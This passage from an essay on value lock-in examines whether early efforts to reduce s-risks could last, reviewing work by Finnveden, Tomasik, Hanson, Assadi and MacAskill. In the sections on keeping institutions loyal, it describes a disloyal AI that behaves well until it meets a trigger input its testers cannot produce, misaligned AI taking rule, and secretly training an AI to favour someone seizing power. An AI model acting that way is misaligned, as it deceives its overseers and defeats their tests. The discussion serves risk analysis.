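Uncertainty about r favours long-term work, for the same reason that uncertainty about the date does. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand, or to put the chance that r is one in a million or lower, given settlement, below one in a thousand. Together these give a probability of only one in a million, but that is enough to make the work on existential risk at least 47 times as good as the public health programmes. He also points out that when the rate of cancelling events is unknown, the effective rate falls over time, because an effect that has lasted long is probably one of the durable ones. For example, if an effort is equally likely to have a half-life of 100 or 10,000 years, about 47 per cent of its expected effect remains after 1,000 years, almost all of it from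 the 10,000-year case.

He concludes that the case for long-term work survives if one is willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that it may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. He takes seriously the worry that this is fanatical. He also thinks that work on existential risk may have an advantage over attempts to change institutions or values, because changes to institutions or values are easier to undo, or to achieve later if the first attempt fails. This counts against much s-risk work. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill likewise requires an effect to be comparable to extinction in its persistence. Changes in values could meet that standard only if something like lock-in made them far harder to reverse than they are now.

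Tarsney's model has no lock-in, and its p already includes any fading in the first 1,000 years. Modelling that fading separately shows when the date of lock-in matters most. If an effort has a half-life of 100 years until lock-in, and lock-in comes only at the end of the 1,000 years, its p is about a thousandth of what it would have been without fading. If humans settle space, a modest increase in later stability makes up for this, as the threshold for r falls from 0.000135 to about 0.000024. Lowering r has such a large effect here because it lets the effort's influence last until civilisation is much larger. If humans stay on Earth, no value of r makes up for the loss. Under the cautious assumptions, the work without early fading would be worth at most six times as much as the public health programmes, even if no cancelling event ever happened. With the fading, it would be worth about a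 thousandth of that, which is far less than the programmes. These figures are based on the value of civilisation's survival, not of preventing suffering, so for s-risks they show only how the quantities interact.

### Calendar years or amount of change

All these calculations measure time in calendar years, but values may drift with the amount of social and technical change instead. For example, Finnveden and colleagues write that farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy and probably made people more willing to accept it, and that the printing press helped Protestantism spread. They also expect that AI able to do human thinking much faster could speed up the social and technical processes behind wars and shifts in power, so a single year might bring a great deal of upheaval.

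In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the idea that AI is especially worrying because it might change faster than our other descendants would. He replies that human culture would also change values fairly quickly without AI, and he asks why clock time should matter at all, rather than the rate at which people experience events. That question applies equally to the hope that early efforts have only a few decades in which to fade.

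Sittler's work on extinction offers a parallel. If each new technology carries its own risk of extinction, the chance of survival depends on how many technologies people invent, not how quickly they invent them. With 500 technologies that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving them all is below 1 per cent, whether people invent them over 50 years or 5,000. Similarly, if each major upheaval gives people a reason to abandon an earlier norm, the norm is no more likely to last when the upheavals all happen within a decade.

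To see how this changes the first table, suppose lock-in comes after 30 years, and change continues at today's pace for the first 20 years before AI speeds it up for the last 10. The half-lives below are in years of change at today's pace.

| Change during the last decade | Half-life 5 | Half-life 100 | Half-life 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years' worth (no speed-up) | 1.6% | 81% | 99.8% |
| 100 years' worth | Practically nil | 44% | 99% |
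| 300 years' worth | Practically nil | 11% | 98% |
| 1,000 years' worth | Practically nil | 0.1% | 93% |

The last row is almost the same as the first table's column for lock-in after 1,000 years. If AI causes a thousand years' worth of change in the decade before lock-in, an early lock-in date does not help early efforts last.

The order of events then matters more than the date of lock-in. Suppose the half-life is 100 years of change at today's pace, and the decade from year 20 to year 30 contains 300 years' worth of change. Carry-through is 87 per cent if lock-in comes just before that decade and 11 per cent if it comes just after. If lock-in does not come until year 1,000, but change slows to a tenth of today's pace after the decade of upheaval, perhaps because most important technologies already exist, carry-through is still about 6 per cent. The decade of upheaval therefore reduces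 carry-through far more than the following 970 years do.

Assuming that decay depends only on the amount of change is probably too pessimistic, because some causes of drift depend on calendar time. One is generational replacement, which does not speed up just because technology does. If half of the decay depended on calendar time and half on the amount of change, carry-through in year 30 would be about 30 per cent instead of 11 per cent.

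AI might also speed up lock-in. In the constant-chance model, multiplying both λ and δ by the same number leaves λ / (λ + δ) unchanged. In the earlier example, with a half-life of 100 years and an average wait of 1,000, carry-through stays at 13 per cent if AI makes both drift and lock-in 30 times faster. It falls to 0.5 per cent if AI speeds up only drift by that factor, and rises to 81 per cent if AI speeds up only lock-in. Rapid AI progress therefore helps early efforts last only if it speeds up lock-in by a larger factor than drift.

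## Why lock-in could follow soon after human-level AI

Human-level AI might speed up lock-in by making it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend this claim in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, arguing that people could store values without losing any detail, that AI systems could keep an institution working towards those values, and that an institution with enough power could prevent anything on Earth from disrupting it. None of these three claims is about how likely people are to do this.

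### Storing values without loss

Founders and rulers have always had to pass on their values through speech and writing, which leave out a great deal. The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world, but nobody can ask them about the moral problems that new technology raises. With human-level AI, an institution could preserve a mind that answers such questions. This might be a whole-brain emulation, which is a working digital copy of a person's brain, or a new AI system that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

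A digital mind is a file, and a file can last for a very long time if someone keeps repairing it. In a reply to a reader of Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden estimated how much extra storage this would take. He assumed that each bit of computer memory has about a 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> chance of flipping each day, which gives a single bit only a 0.4 per cent chance of staying unchanged for a billion years. But if the computer keeps several copies of every bit and resets them to the majority value once a day, an error becomes permanent only if most of the copies flip on the same day.

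| Copies of each bit | A petabyte (a million gigabytes) after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99% of bits have flipped at least once |
| 3 | About two million errors |
| 5 | 99.99% chance of no errors |

To guard against fires and earthquakes, the institution could keep the whole archive at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its archive on any day, and the institution replaces a lost archive within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one archive survives at all times. Altogether this takes 25 times as much storage as a single copy. The reader wondered whether that would disadvantage a civilisation against less careful rivals. Finnveden thought it might if the civilisation protected all its data this way, but not if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

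An institution can similarly protect computation by running each part of a calculation on several machines and using the most common output. The error rate falls exponentially as machines are added, so protecting a calculation of w steps increases the total to only about w × log(w) steps.

These estimates assume that errors at different sites are independent, which they would not be in a world war or if somebody decided to delete every copy. They also assume a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. The safety of stored values therefore depends on the institution that looks after them.

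### Keeping an institution loyal

A perfect copy of a constitution does not make anyone obey it. Human officials also care about their own survival and status, whereas developers might be able to build AI systems that pursue only the institution's goal. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A dominant institution could ban competing AI systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. Its founders might also accept an AI that only roughly shared their values, since the alternative is to hand power to successive human generations, each of which might change those values further.

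If developers fail to align AI, the authors think misaligned AI systems would probably rule, rather than the world returning to ordinary human politics. They do not discuss whether a world ruled by misaligned AI would be stable.

An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. People's values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Developers might be able to remove most of these causes in an AI system, but it has to keep learning to do its job. If its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could change them.

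To limit this drift, an institution facing an important decision could start a fresh copy of the AI it began with, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution. The institution could also give many fresh copies the same facts in different orders and go with the majority, so that a few copies that drifted at random would be outvoted. For long tasks, copies that have learned little could supervise copies that have learned a lot. For example, an AI working as an engineer might spend years on a problem, but a copy that had thought about it only briefly would have to approve each new design.

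Testing is harder, because a disloyal AI might behave well until it sees an input its testers cannot produce. For example, it might wait for the prime factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check. The institution could supervise an AI more closely whenever such an input appears, or use tools that read its internal computations. The authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build AI that is transparent enough.

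They are more confident that values could be stored and disruption prevented than that AI systems would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but have no argument that rules out every source of drift. On balance, they think an institution could probably remove almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

Some of these methods might cause suffering themselves. An institution might put thousands of copies of a mind through stressful simulations to check their loyalty, then reset them all. The authors acknowledge that this could be a moral catastrophe if AI systems can suffer, although it may be possible to design minds that such treatment does not harm. On a large enough scale, such suffering would be an incidental s-risk, and it could occur even if the values being preserved were harmless.

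### Errors that nobody notices

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophical problems in AI safety, raised a different worry in a comment on Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. In Dai's example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of creating as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new kind of artificial mind would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument exploits a flaw in how all the civilisation's AI systems reason, and the new minds produce something else. The stored goal has not changed and every AI is still loyal to it, but the civilisation no longer does what its founders intended.

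Resets and majority votes would not help much, because the original AI and all its copies have the same flaw. There might also be nobody else to notice the mistake. Dai expects an advanced economy to consist of copies of one central AI, or of systems that share its values, because this wastes the fewest resources. Similarly, a permanent ban on creating minds that suffer could stay in force for a million years and still fail if every AI enforcing it used the same mistaken test for suffering.

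Finnveden's reply depends on what the civilisation wants. If it wants to go on thinking about its values, he broadly agrees that nobody knows whether its reasoning would lead to the right answers, though he guesses that a competent, open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would probably find them. If it cares more about stability, it could have most of its AI systems do narrow jobs, a few develop technology, and none do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He adds that this seems like a bad idea. A civilisation even more afraid of drift could also stop technological progress, so that it never had to apply its values to a new situation.

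Dai doubts that a civilisation could stop philosophy without also stopping technology, since using a new technology safely often requires answering philosophical questions. Dai accepts that lock-in is feasible for people willing to sacrifice anything for it, but thinks the size of the sacrifice matters more than whether lock-in is feasible. If the only reliable method destroyed 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, few thoughtful people would choose it.

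This makes the objection stronger against some kinds of lock-in than others. Banning philosophy is a small sacrifice for a regime that never wants to question its ideology, but a large one for a society that wants to find out what is right. If Dai is correct, the easiest values to lock in are those their holders least want to examine. That is worrying for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead later generations to stop tolerating large-scale suffering.

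### Disasters, rebels and rivals

An outside event could still destroy an institution that has stored its values and whose AI systems remain loyal. Ord estimates a risk of about one in 10,000 that a natural disaster this century causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. If the risk per century stayed the same, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years, so the argument depends on an AI-run institution being sturdier than humanity is now.

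Finnveden and colleagues think a civilization run by AI would survive natural threats. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight and kills crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Biological diseases would not affect them. The ageing sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth within one to two billion years, which leaves plenty of time to move to other solar systems.

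Many coups succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and loyal AI systems would do neither. The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting computing hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell sixfold every decade, at the slow end of the historical range, it would be about $2,400 a year after two decades. The authors doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and from leaving to found a civilisation elsewhere.

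The paper's main uncertainty here is cybersecurity, because a single hack might do far more damage in a highly centralised world than in a divided one. Aliens are another exception, since they might be stronger than the institution when the two first meet, but the paper's preferred models suggest that this meeting is probably billions of years away.

All this assumes the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and his co-authors suppose that most of the world's powers agree to create it, and claim only that this is feasible. The LessWrong post *Here Are The Pathways* describes less peaceful routes. Someone might secretly train a widely used AI system to favour them, then seize power with it, or a war between great powers might leave one state in control. MacAskill expects that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, one country or alliance will become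 far stronger than all the others, because even a small lead could soon become decisive.

But lock-in might not require a single dominant power. Two countries could design their military and police AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could verify what the other's systems would do. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), add that such a treaty could persist even if both sides came to regret it.

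Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Lasting for trillions of years is harder because it requires space travel and leaves more time for aliens or unknown physical events to interfere. Aliens aside, they think trillion-year stability is more likely than not to be possible, and they consider their arguments strong enough to support a probability of at least 20 per cent. The reply to the washing-out objection does not depend on trillion-year stability, since a state that lasts for millions of years could preserve early influence for far longer than recorded history.

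### What has ended past regimes

The most obvious evidence against the argument is that no government has lasted anything like a million years. How strong this evidence is depends on why past governments fell and whether the same causes will continue.

Conquest ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat because there would be no other countries. No world government has ever existed, but the technology to run one did not exist until recently, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

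Death forces every regime to find new leaders, who may have different ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited it, the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. If so, most dictators would soon have lost power in some other way, and longer lives alone would not produce lock-in. MacAskill therefore imagines a more extreme case, in which Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. This would remove both the problem of succession and the risk of disloyal subordinates.

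Children also grow up with different values from their parents. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose designers choose what they want, and he thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A future dictator's subjects might sincerely support him because they were designed to, so he would not need to watch them.

A free society could make a similar mistake. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, designing successors to share today's moral views would end it. For example, if most people still thought that the suffering of digital minds didn't matter, they might pass that view on permanently.

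New technology has changed values by altering how people live and communicate, as farming and the printing press did. This would stop at technological maturity, when nearly every important technology already exists. Finnveden and colleagues think the political effects of new technology could end earlier. Once one coalition has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, a new invention is unlikely to help a weak group overpower it.

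None of these changes is certain, and a regime would have to escape all the main causes of collapse to last. But past regimes depended on mortal leaders and human subordinates, and most had foreign enemies, so their failure is weaker evidence than it seems that a regime without those weaknesses would also fail.

### Lock-in without a dominant institution

Individuals could also lock in their own values. MacAskill thinks that people will probably be able to edit their beliefs and preferences precisely, starting with digital people, whose minds are stored as code. A religious believer might choose to be unable to doubt, or a party member might prove his loyalty by making it permanent. Communities could pressure others to make themselves incapable of holding views the community finds repugnant. Some edits would be self-perpetuating, as when someone chooses both to obey a teacher and to keep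 wanting to obey. These choices would matter for the long-term future if the people who made them also held power for a very long time.

Settling space could lock in the balance of power among groups even if they never agree on anything. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a group might be able to defend a star system against a much richer attacker. An attacker would have trouble hitting a target from light-years away, and defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, whoever first acquired a star system could keep it indefinitely.

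The way people divided up the stars would then have a lasting effect. Under a rule of "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began would hold most of the resources from then on. In an auction, the richest groups would. This lock-in could happen without anyone intending it, and it might not take long. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

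But past advantages in defence did not last. Castles and trenches protected defenders until somebody invented a way to overcome them. Defence would have to remain easier than attack until technological maturity, and nobody can confirm in advance that it will.

Finnveden and colleagues describe another way values might stabilise with little deliberate effort. In this scenario, technology stops changing, people stop dying of old age, anyone can cheaply give an AI system any goal, and AI systems with different final goals are equally good at gaining resources and power. The last condition matters because otherwise the most competitive values could gradually displace the rest. They call this combination "not very unlikely", but each part is a large assumption.

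### Why the gap might be short

These mechanisms could take centuries to arrive at technology's present pace. MacAskill expects human-level AI to speed up research so much that many of the relevant inventions arrive within years or decades. Such rapid change would also threaten the people in charge, because new weapons could kill them and highly persuasive new ideologies could turn their supporters against them.

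Rulers would have reasons to seek stability even if they cared nothing about the distant future. If AI packs decades of wars and power shifts into a few years, a leader who only wants to die peacefully in office may have to make society much more stable than it is today. That could mean vetting every important AI system or enforcing international agreements centrally. Much of the effort comes at the start, so a government that has secured stability for decades might need little extra effort to extend it to centuries.

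This partly answers the worry that rapid change would undo early efforts before lock-in could preserve them. The faster society changes, the more its rulers have to gain by stopping the change. But rulers would be responding to upheaval that had already begun, and a norm or law won in calmer times might not survive until their response took effect.

Longer lives would strengthen rulers' incentive to lock in their regimes. A ruler who expects to die at 80 gains little personally from a regime that lasts for 1,000 years, but one who might live that long has a selfish reason to want it. MacAskill adds that superintelligent advisers could tell such rulers exactly how to stay in power. Rulers could also secure their power in stages, using each secure period to prepare for a longer one.

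Great wealth would make stability easier to afford. A society rich enough to give everyone on Earth an extremely comfortable life might not miss the money it spent on entrenching its institutions. Finnveden and his co-authors think getting rival powers to agree is a much larger obstacle than cost. They speculate that AI could also help rivals reach agreement, because the rivals could build AI systems that embody a compromise and have the power to enforce it.

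### From feasible to likely

Many kinds of people might want some form of lock-in. Religious and political movements might want to preserve their doctrines, and libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. Even people with no fixed vision of the future might want to ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. MacAskill thinks that leaving values open could come to seem reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later.

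He supports this with a long record of attempts to eliminate rival beliefs. In the 13th century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In 16th-century England, Mary I burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics. These examples are good evidence that powerful people try to entrench their views, but weaker evidence that they succeed, since Elizabeth reversed Mary's policy almost immediately. The case for lock-in therefore depends on powerful people continuing to try and on new technology helping them succeed more often.

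Those motives may also change or conflict. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody might choose to create an institution whose goal they could never revise. They also acknowledge that most people might reach similar conclusions after enough thought, which would make the future depend less on who held power first.

Governments can also acquire a capability without using it. In a November 2026 episode of Forethought's *ForeWord* podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed whether the United States could shut its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Parrack still expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but not to use them.

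## Why lock-in might come late or never

Even if human-level AI makes stable institutions feasible, values might keep changing for thousands of years, or for as long as civilisation lasts. Some writers think value drift is very hard to stop in a large society of competing agents. Others think it would be a strange coincidence if values settled just after the present generation. If either group is right, the effects of early work on s-risks have much more than a few decades to fade.

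### Goals spread across a society

Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, doubts that a future civilisation could easily hold its goals fixed. One of his arguments concerns where those goals would be:

1. Advanced AI may take the form of a society of agents that pursue their own aims, with no single goal guiding the whole.
2. What such a society does depends on how its members interact, so it changes whenever the membership or the balance of power changes.
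3. Fixing its goals would require controlling the members, which no government has managed for long.
4. Its goals will therefore probably keep drifting, even under a world government.

Tomasik finds this picture sensible because ecosystems and economies already work this way, as do human brains, whose competing impulses gain and lose strength. Suppose a government elected by digital minds bans the creation of minds that suffer. If opponents of the ban copy themselves faster than its supporters do, voters will eventually repeal it, even if nobody changes their mind.

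The best reply is to challenge the third premise. Tomasik grants that past totalitarian governments had only brief success in making everyone share their values, but he thinks permanent conformity is more likely in a digital society, where a government could edit its subjects' code and monitor them easily. Most computers already do almost everything people tell them to, though this may change as more software learns its goals from data. The argument is therefore weaker for a dictatorship than for a society where power stays dispersed. This makes agential s-risks more worrying, because a sadistic ruler with total control would also be the kind of ruler best able to prevent value drift.

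### Goals that are easy to edit

Human values have changed a great deal, but some principles appear in every culture. Tomasik thinks these principles are shared partly because human brains are similar and evolve slowly. A developer can rewrite an AI system's goals or redesign it completely far faster than evolution can alter a brain. Unless people work hard to preserve goals, he expects human-level AI to speed up value drift, especially if some goals help AI systems outcompete others.

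But easy editing also makes changes easier to undo. An institution can restore an AI system from a saved copy, which nobody can do with a person's brain. Tomasik accepts that many agents would want to do this, because a change of goals looks bad by the standard of their current goals.

Repeated self-improvement creates a further problem. If an AI system modifies itself many times, and each modification has a small independent chance of altering its goals, the chances add up. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI making a billion modifications without proving each one correct is effectively guaranteed to go wrong. The arithmetic supports him unless the risk at each step is extraordinarily low:

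| Chance that one modification alters the goals | Chance that the goals survive a billion modifications |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Practically nil |
| 1 in a billion | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% |

Proof might achieve such low error rates, but Tomasik thinks it would be extremely difficult. The most likely route to human-level AI is through learning systems that nobody can fully interpret, and each version would have to verify a successor more intelligent than itself. He also doubts that asking a human to approve every important step would help, since voters already struggle to judge which policies would give them what they want.

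Yudkowsky assumes in his calculation that errors accumulate. If an institution tested every new version of its AI against a stored original, only the errors its tests missed would accumulate, and it could stop improving the AI long before the billionth modification. If it made 1,000 modifications, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of altering the goals, and its tests caught 99 per cent of the errors, the goals would have about a 99 per cent chance of surviving. Dai's worry about flaws shared by every copy still applies, because the tests would miss those every time. Tomasik also points out that competing AI systems may have to improve themselves quickly even if this makes their goals less reliable, whereas a dominant institution could wait.

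### Fixed in the end, but alien

Tomasik also thinks values could drift a long way before anyone locks them in. He imagines a scientifically minded mammal 50 million years ago that notices its ancestors' tails have been getting longer since the dinosaurs died out (a trend he made up) and concludes that tails will keep getting longer forever. People who expect compassion to keep spreading because deliberate cruelty has declined for a few centuries may be making the same mistake. By default, he expects our descendants' values to be as different from ours as we are from that mammal.

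If so, lock-in could preserve almost nothing of what people care about today. The recent widening of moral concern would then give little reassurance that the final values will rule out large-scale suffering.

But the argument depends on a great deal of change happening before lock-in, so it cannot show that lock-in is far away. The mammal could not preserve the length of its tail and had no wish to, but if people can build stable institutions within decades of human-level AI, they might fix values that are still recognisably human. Even a short period before lock-in could bring enormous change, though, and the first values to be fixed might be those of a misaligned AI.

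### Competition between fixed values

Robin Hanson treats value drift as a normal feature of large systems. His argument combines several claims:

1. In a large, complex system, many different parts influence what the system does, so there is no small part where its values are stored and could be protected.
2. Even if every agent's values were fixed, the mix of values would change as some agents gained influence and others lost it.
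3. Preventing this would take worldwide coordination or a single dominant power.
4. Neither is close.

The second claim allows for the possibility that alignment research succeeds. In a 2018 post that Tomasik quotes, Hanson supposes that developers store an AI's values in a small, separate module with several backups. Each AI's values might then drift much less than a human's do, but AIs would still compete with each other. If 1 per cent of AIs wanted to multiply as fast as possible and doubled their numbers every year, while the other 99 per cent never grew, the first group would make up 91 per cent of the population after ten years, even though no AI had changed its goals. Hanson concluded that people might someday coordinate to stop value drift, but doubted that they were close enough to even consider it.

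In his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) applies this view to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He says that the book mixes up two routes to stable values. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and enforces its values everywhere. In the other, decentralised competition in a stable environment gradually selects the fittest values.

Hanson thinks immortality does little to make the first route likely. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete and none of them dominates the world. Nations, cities and firms can outlive all their members, but their values often change. Software doesn't age biologically, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it tends to deteriorate. Hanson finds only one scenario in the book that would be enough for the first route, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that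 it soon surpasses all of humanity combined. He is sceptical of that scenario, and even if it happened, he expects the AI would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

These examples show that immortality is not enough by itself to lock in values. They are weaker evidence against lock-in by the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which would also have loyal AI staff, error correction and no serious rivals. Nations change partly because new citizens replace old ones, and software changes partly because people choose to change it. If the first alien rival appeared only after a billion years, early influence would still have ample time to matter.

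Competition is therefore the central issue. Karnofsky agrees that technology seems less likely to remove competition than any other cause of change. But he thinks competition could end without one AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, either because a binding agreement divides the galaxy or because defenders in space have a lasting advantage. Paul Christiano has also argued that shares of influence could stay constant on average if AI systems faithfully served their owners.

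Hanson thinks competition may eventually make values converge, and guesses that this would happen much faster if powerful central bodies regulated competition. In his book, MacAskill proposes such regulation to give humanity time to reflect, for example through international limits on each country's population. If Hanson is right, a body with the power to enforce those limits could bring about the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

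### A future that nobody chose

Competition could also leave nobody in control of the future. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The paper's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Most of them would probably have rejected this outcome, but they had no way to decide together.

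Assadi identifies three conditions that could let a civilisation choose its future:

- A world government bans practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- Without a world government, separate powers coordinate strongly enough to prevent such practices.
- Defence is so much easier than attack that each group can ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

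P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi does not put numbers on these probabilities, but a few examples show how the multiplication works:

| Chance that each condition fails, given that the earlier ones have failed | Minimum chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
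| 80% | 51% |

Someone who gave all three conditions the same chance would have to be at least 78 per cent confident in each one, even after the others had failed, to keep the minimum below 1 per cent. These figures assume that humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If there is a 10 per cent chance of either happening first, the 12.5 per cent minimum falls to about 11 per cent. The figures are minimums because a condition might hold for a while and then lapse. For example, a world government could rule for a million years and then split into competing states with most of the future still ahead.

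Each condition except world government has some precedent. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farming peoples could not yet reach them by sea. World government might result from uneven growth. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar acceleration might raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95.

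If rivals rely on AI systems to enforce a treaty, each must be able to detect tampering by the other. In a 2015 programming contest about verifying nuclear disarmament, entrants had to write harmless-looking code that would accept fake warheads as real. The winner's program accepted objects containing very little fissile material. If experts can miss tampering in code written by humans, they could find it even harder to detect in a large neural network.

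An evolutionary future could still become locked in. Once technology stops changing, the most competitive practices could dominate indefinitely. Competition might also change what powerful agents want before they are able to stop it, so whatever they then chose to preserve would already be a product of competition. For example, Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to work harder because they enjoy their work more, or because they become more afraid of underperforming. If fear proved more efficient, the result could be enormous suffering that nobody intended. Competition is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that early efforts can shape values than to doubt that lock-in will happen.

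The best reply is that hunter-gatherers lacked the technology to choose humanity's direction, but a later civilisation may have it. Assadi notes that people today keep many practices that seem to put them at a competitive disadvantage, though he suspects this freedom may be temporary. Population growth could eventually return incomes to subsistence level, and technology may currently be changing too fast for selection to favour the best-adapted institutions. He also warns that trying to prevent an evolutionary future could make things worse, because a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny.

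### Why our generation?

Tomasik appeals to a generalised Copernican principle to argue that an early lock-in is unlikely because it would make the present so unusual. Many forms of life have existed on Earth over billions of years, and it would be very surprising if 21st-century humans happened to be the ones whose values survived for billions more. He compares believing this to believing that you are the smartest person alive, since somebody is, but almost everyone who believes it is wrong.

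In the Center for Reducing Suffering's essay on influencing the long-term future, Baumann similarly thinks people should be more sceptical of any belief that gives their own generation unique influence. He guesses that a steady state has less than a 50 per cent chance of arriving within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction. When a reader objected that human-level AI in 30 or 40 years would still be very close by historical standards, he agreed it was a fair point. He also argues that people should act partly as if their influence will last, because they can achieve more if it does, though he admits that this resembles Pascal's wager.

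MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, gives a more precise argument. He measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly, without investing them for later:

1. Before looking at the evidence, people should regard themselves as a random sample of everyone who will ever live.
2. If civilisation survives and spreads, the number of people will be astronomical.
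3. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential is therefore tiny.
4. The evidence that we are is too weak to make it likely.

If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is one in 100 million. Raising it to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a Bayes factor of about 10 million). By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3. The case for an imminent lock-in rests on informal arguments that few outside critics had examined when MacAskill wrote.

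A claim with a low prior can still be easy to establish. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10<sup>68</sup>, but looking at the cards shows which order came up. If they come out in perfect sequence, however, the best explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks that people who conclude they live at the most influential time should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning. The philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

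MacAskill also argues from past experience that perhaps we should pass our resources on to future people, because they may know much more than we do. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and would probably have done more good by passing money on to the present than by spending it. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the distinction between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, but appears to count other lasting changes in values as direct spending, so it is hard to say how his argument applies to someone who campaigns for concern about digital minds.

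Mogensen also objects that the prior has to be averaged over possible population sizes, since nobody knows how many people there will be, and that small populations contribute most to that average. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last. The prior of being among the million most influential people is then at least a tenth of one in 7,700, or about one in 77,000. MacAskill's most striking figure, for a future with a trillion trillion people, was one in a million trillion.

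This correction helps people who worry about extinction more than people who worry about s-risks. The increase in the prior comes from futures that contain few people, but an s-risk involves suffering on a cosmic scale, which requires a great many minds. In futures with that many minds, the prior stays tiny, at least if people should regard themselves as a random sample from a group that includes digital minds.

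A more useful reply for s-risks is that we know roughly where we are in history. We live on one planet, before any settlement of space, while the economy is growing at a rate that cannot last long. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would eventually have to produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill accepts that these facts are strong evidence that the present is unusually influential, but argues that they apply equally to the next few centuries, and that humanity might stay on Earth for tens of thousands of years.

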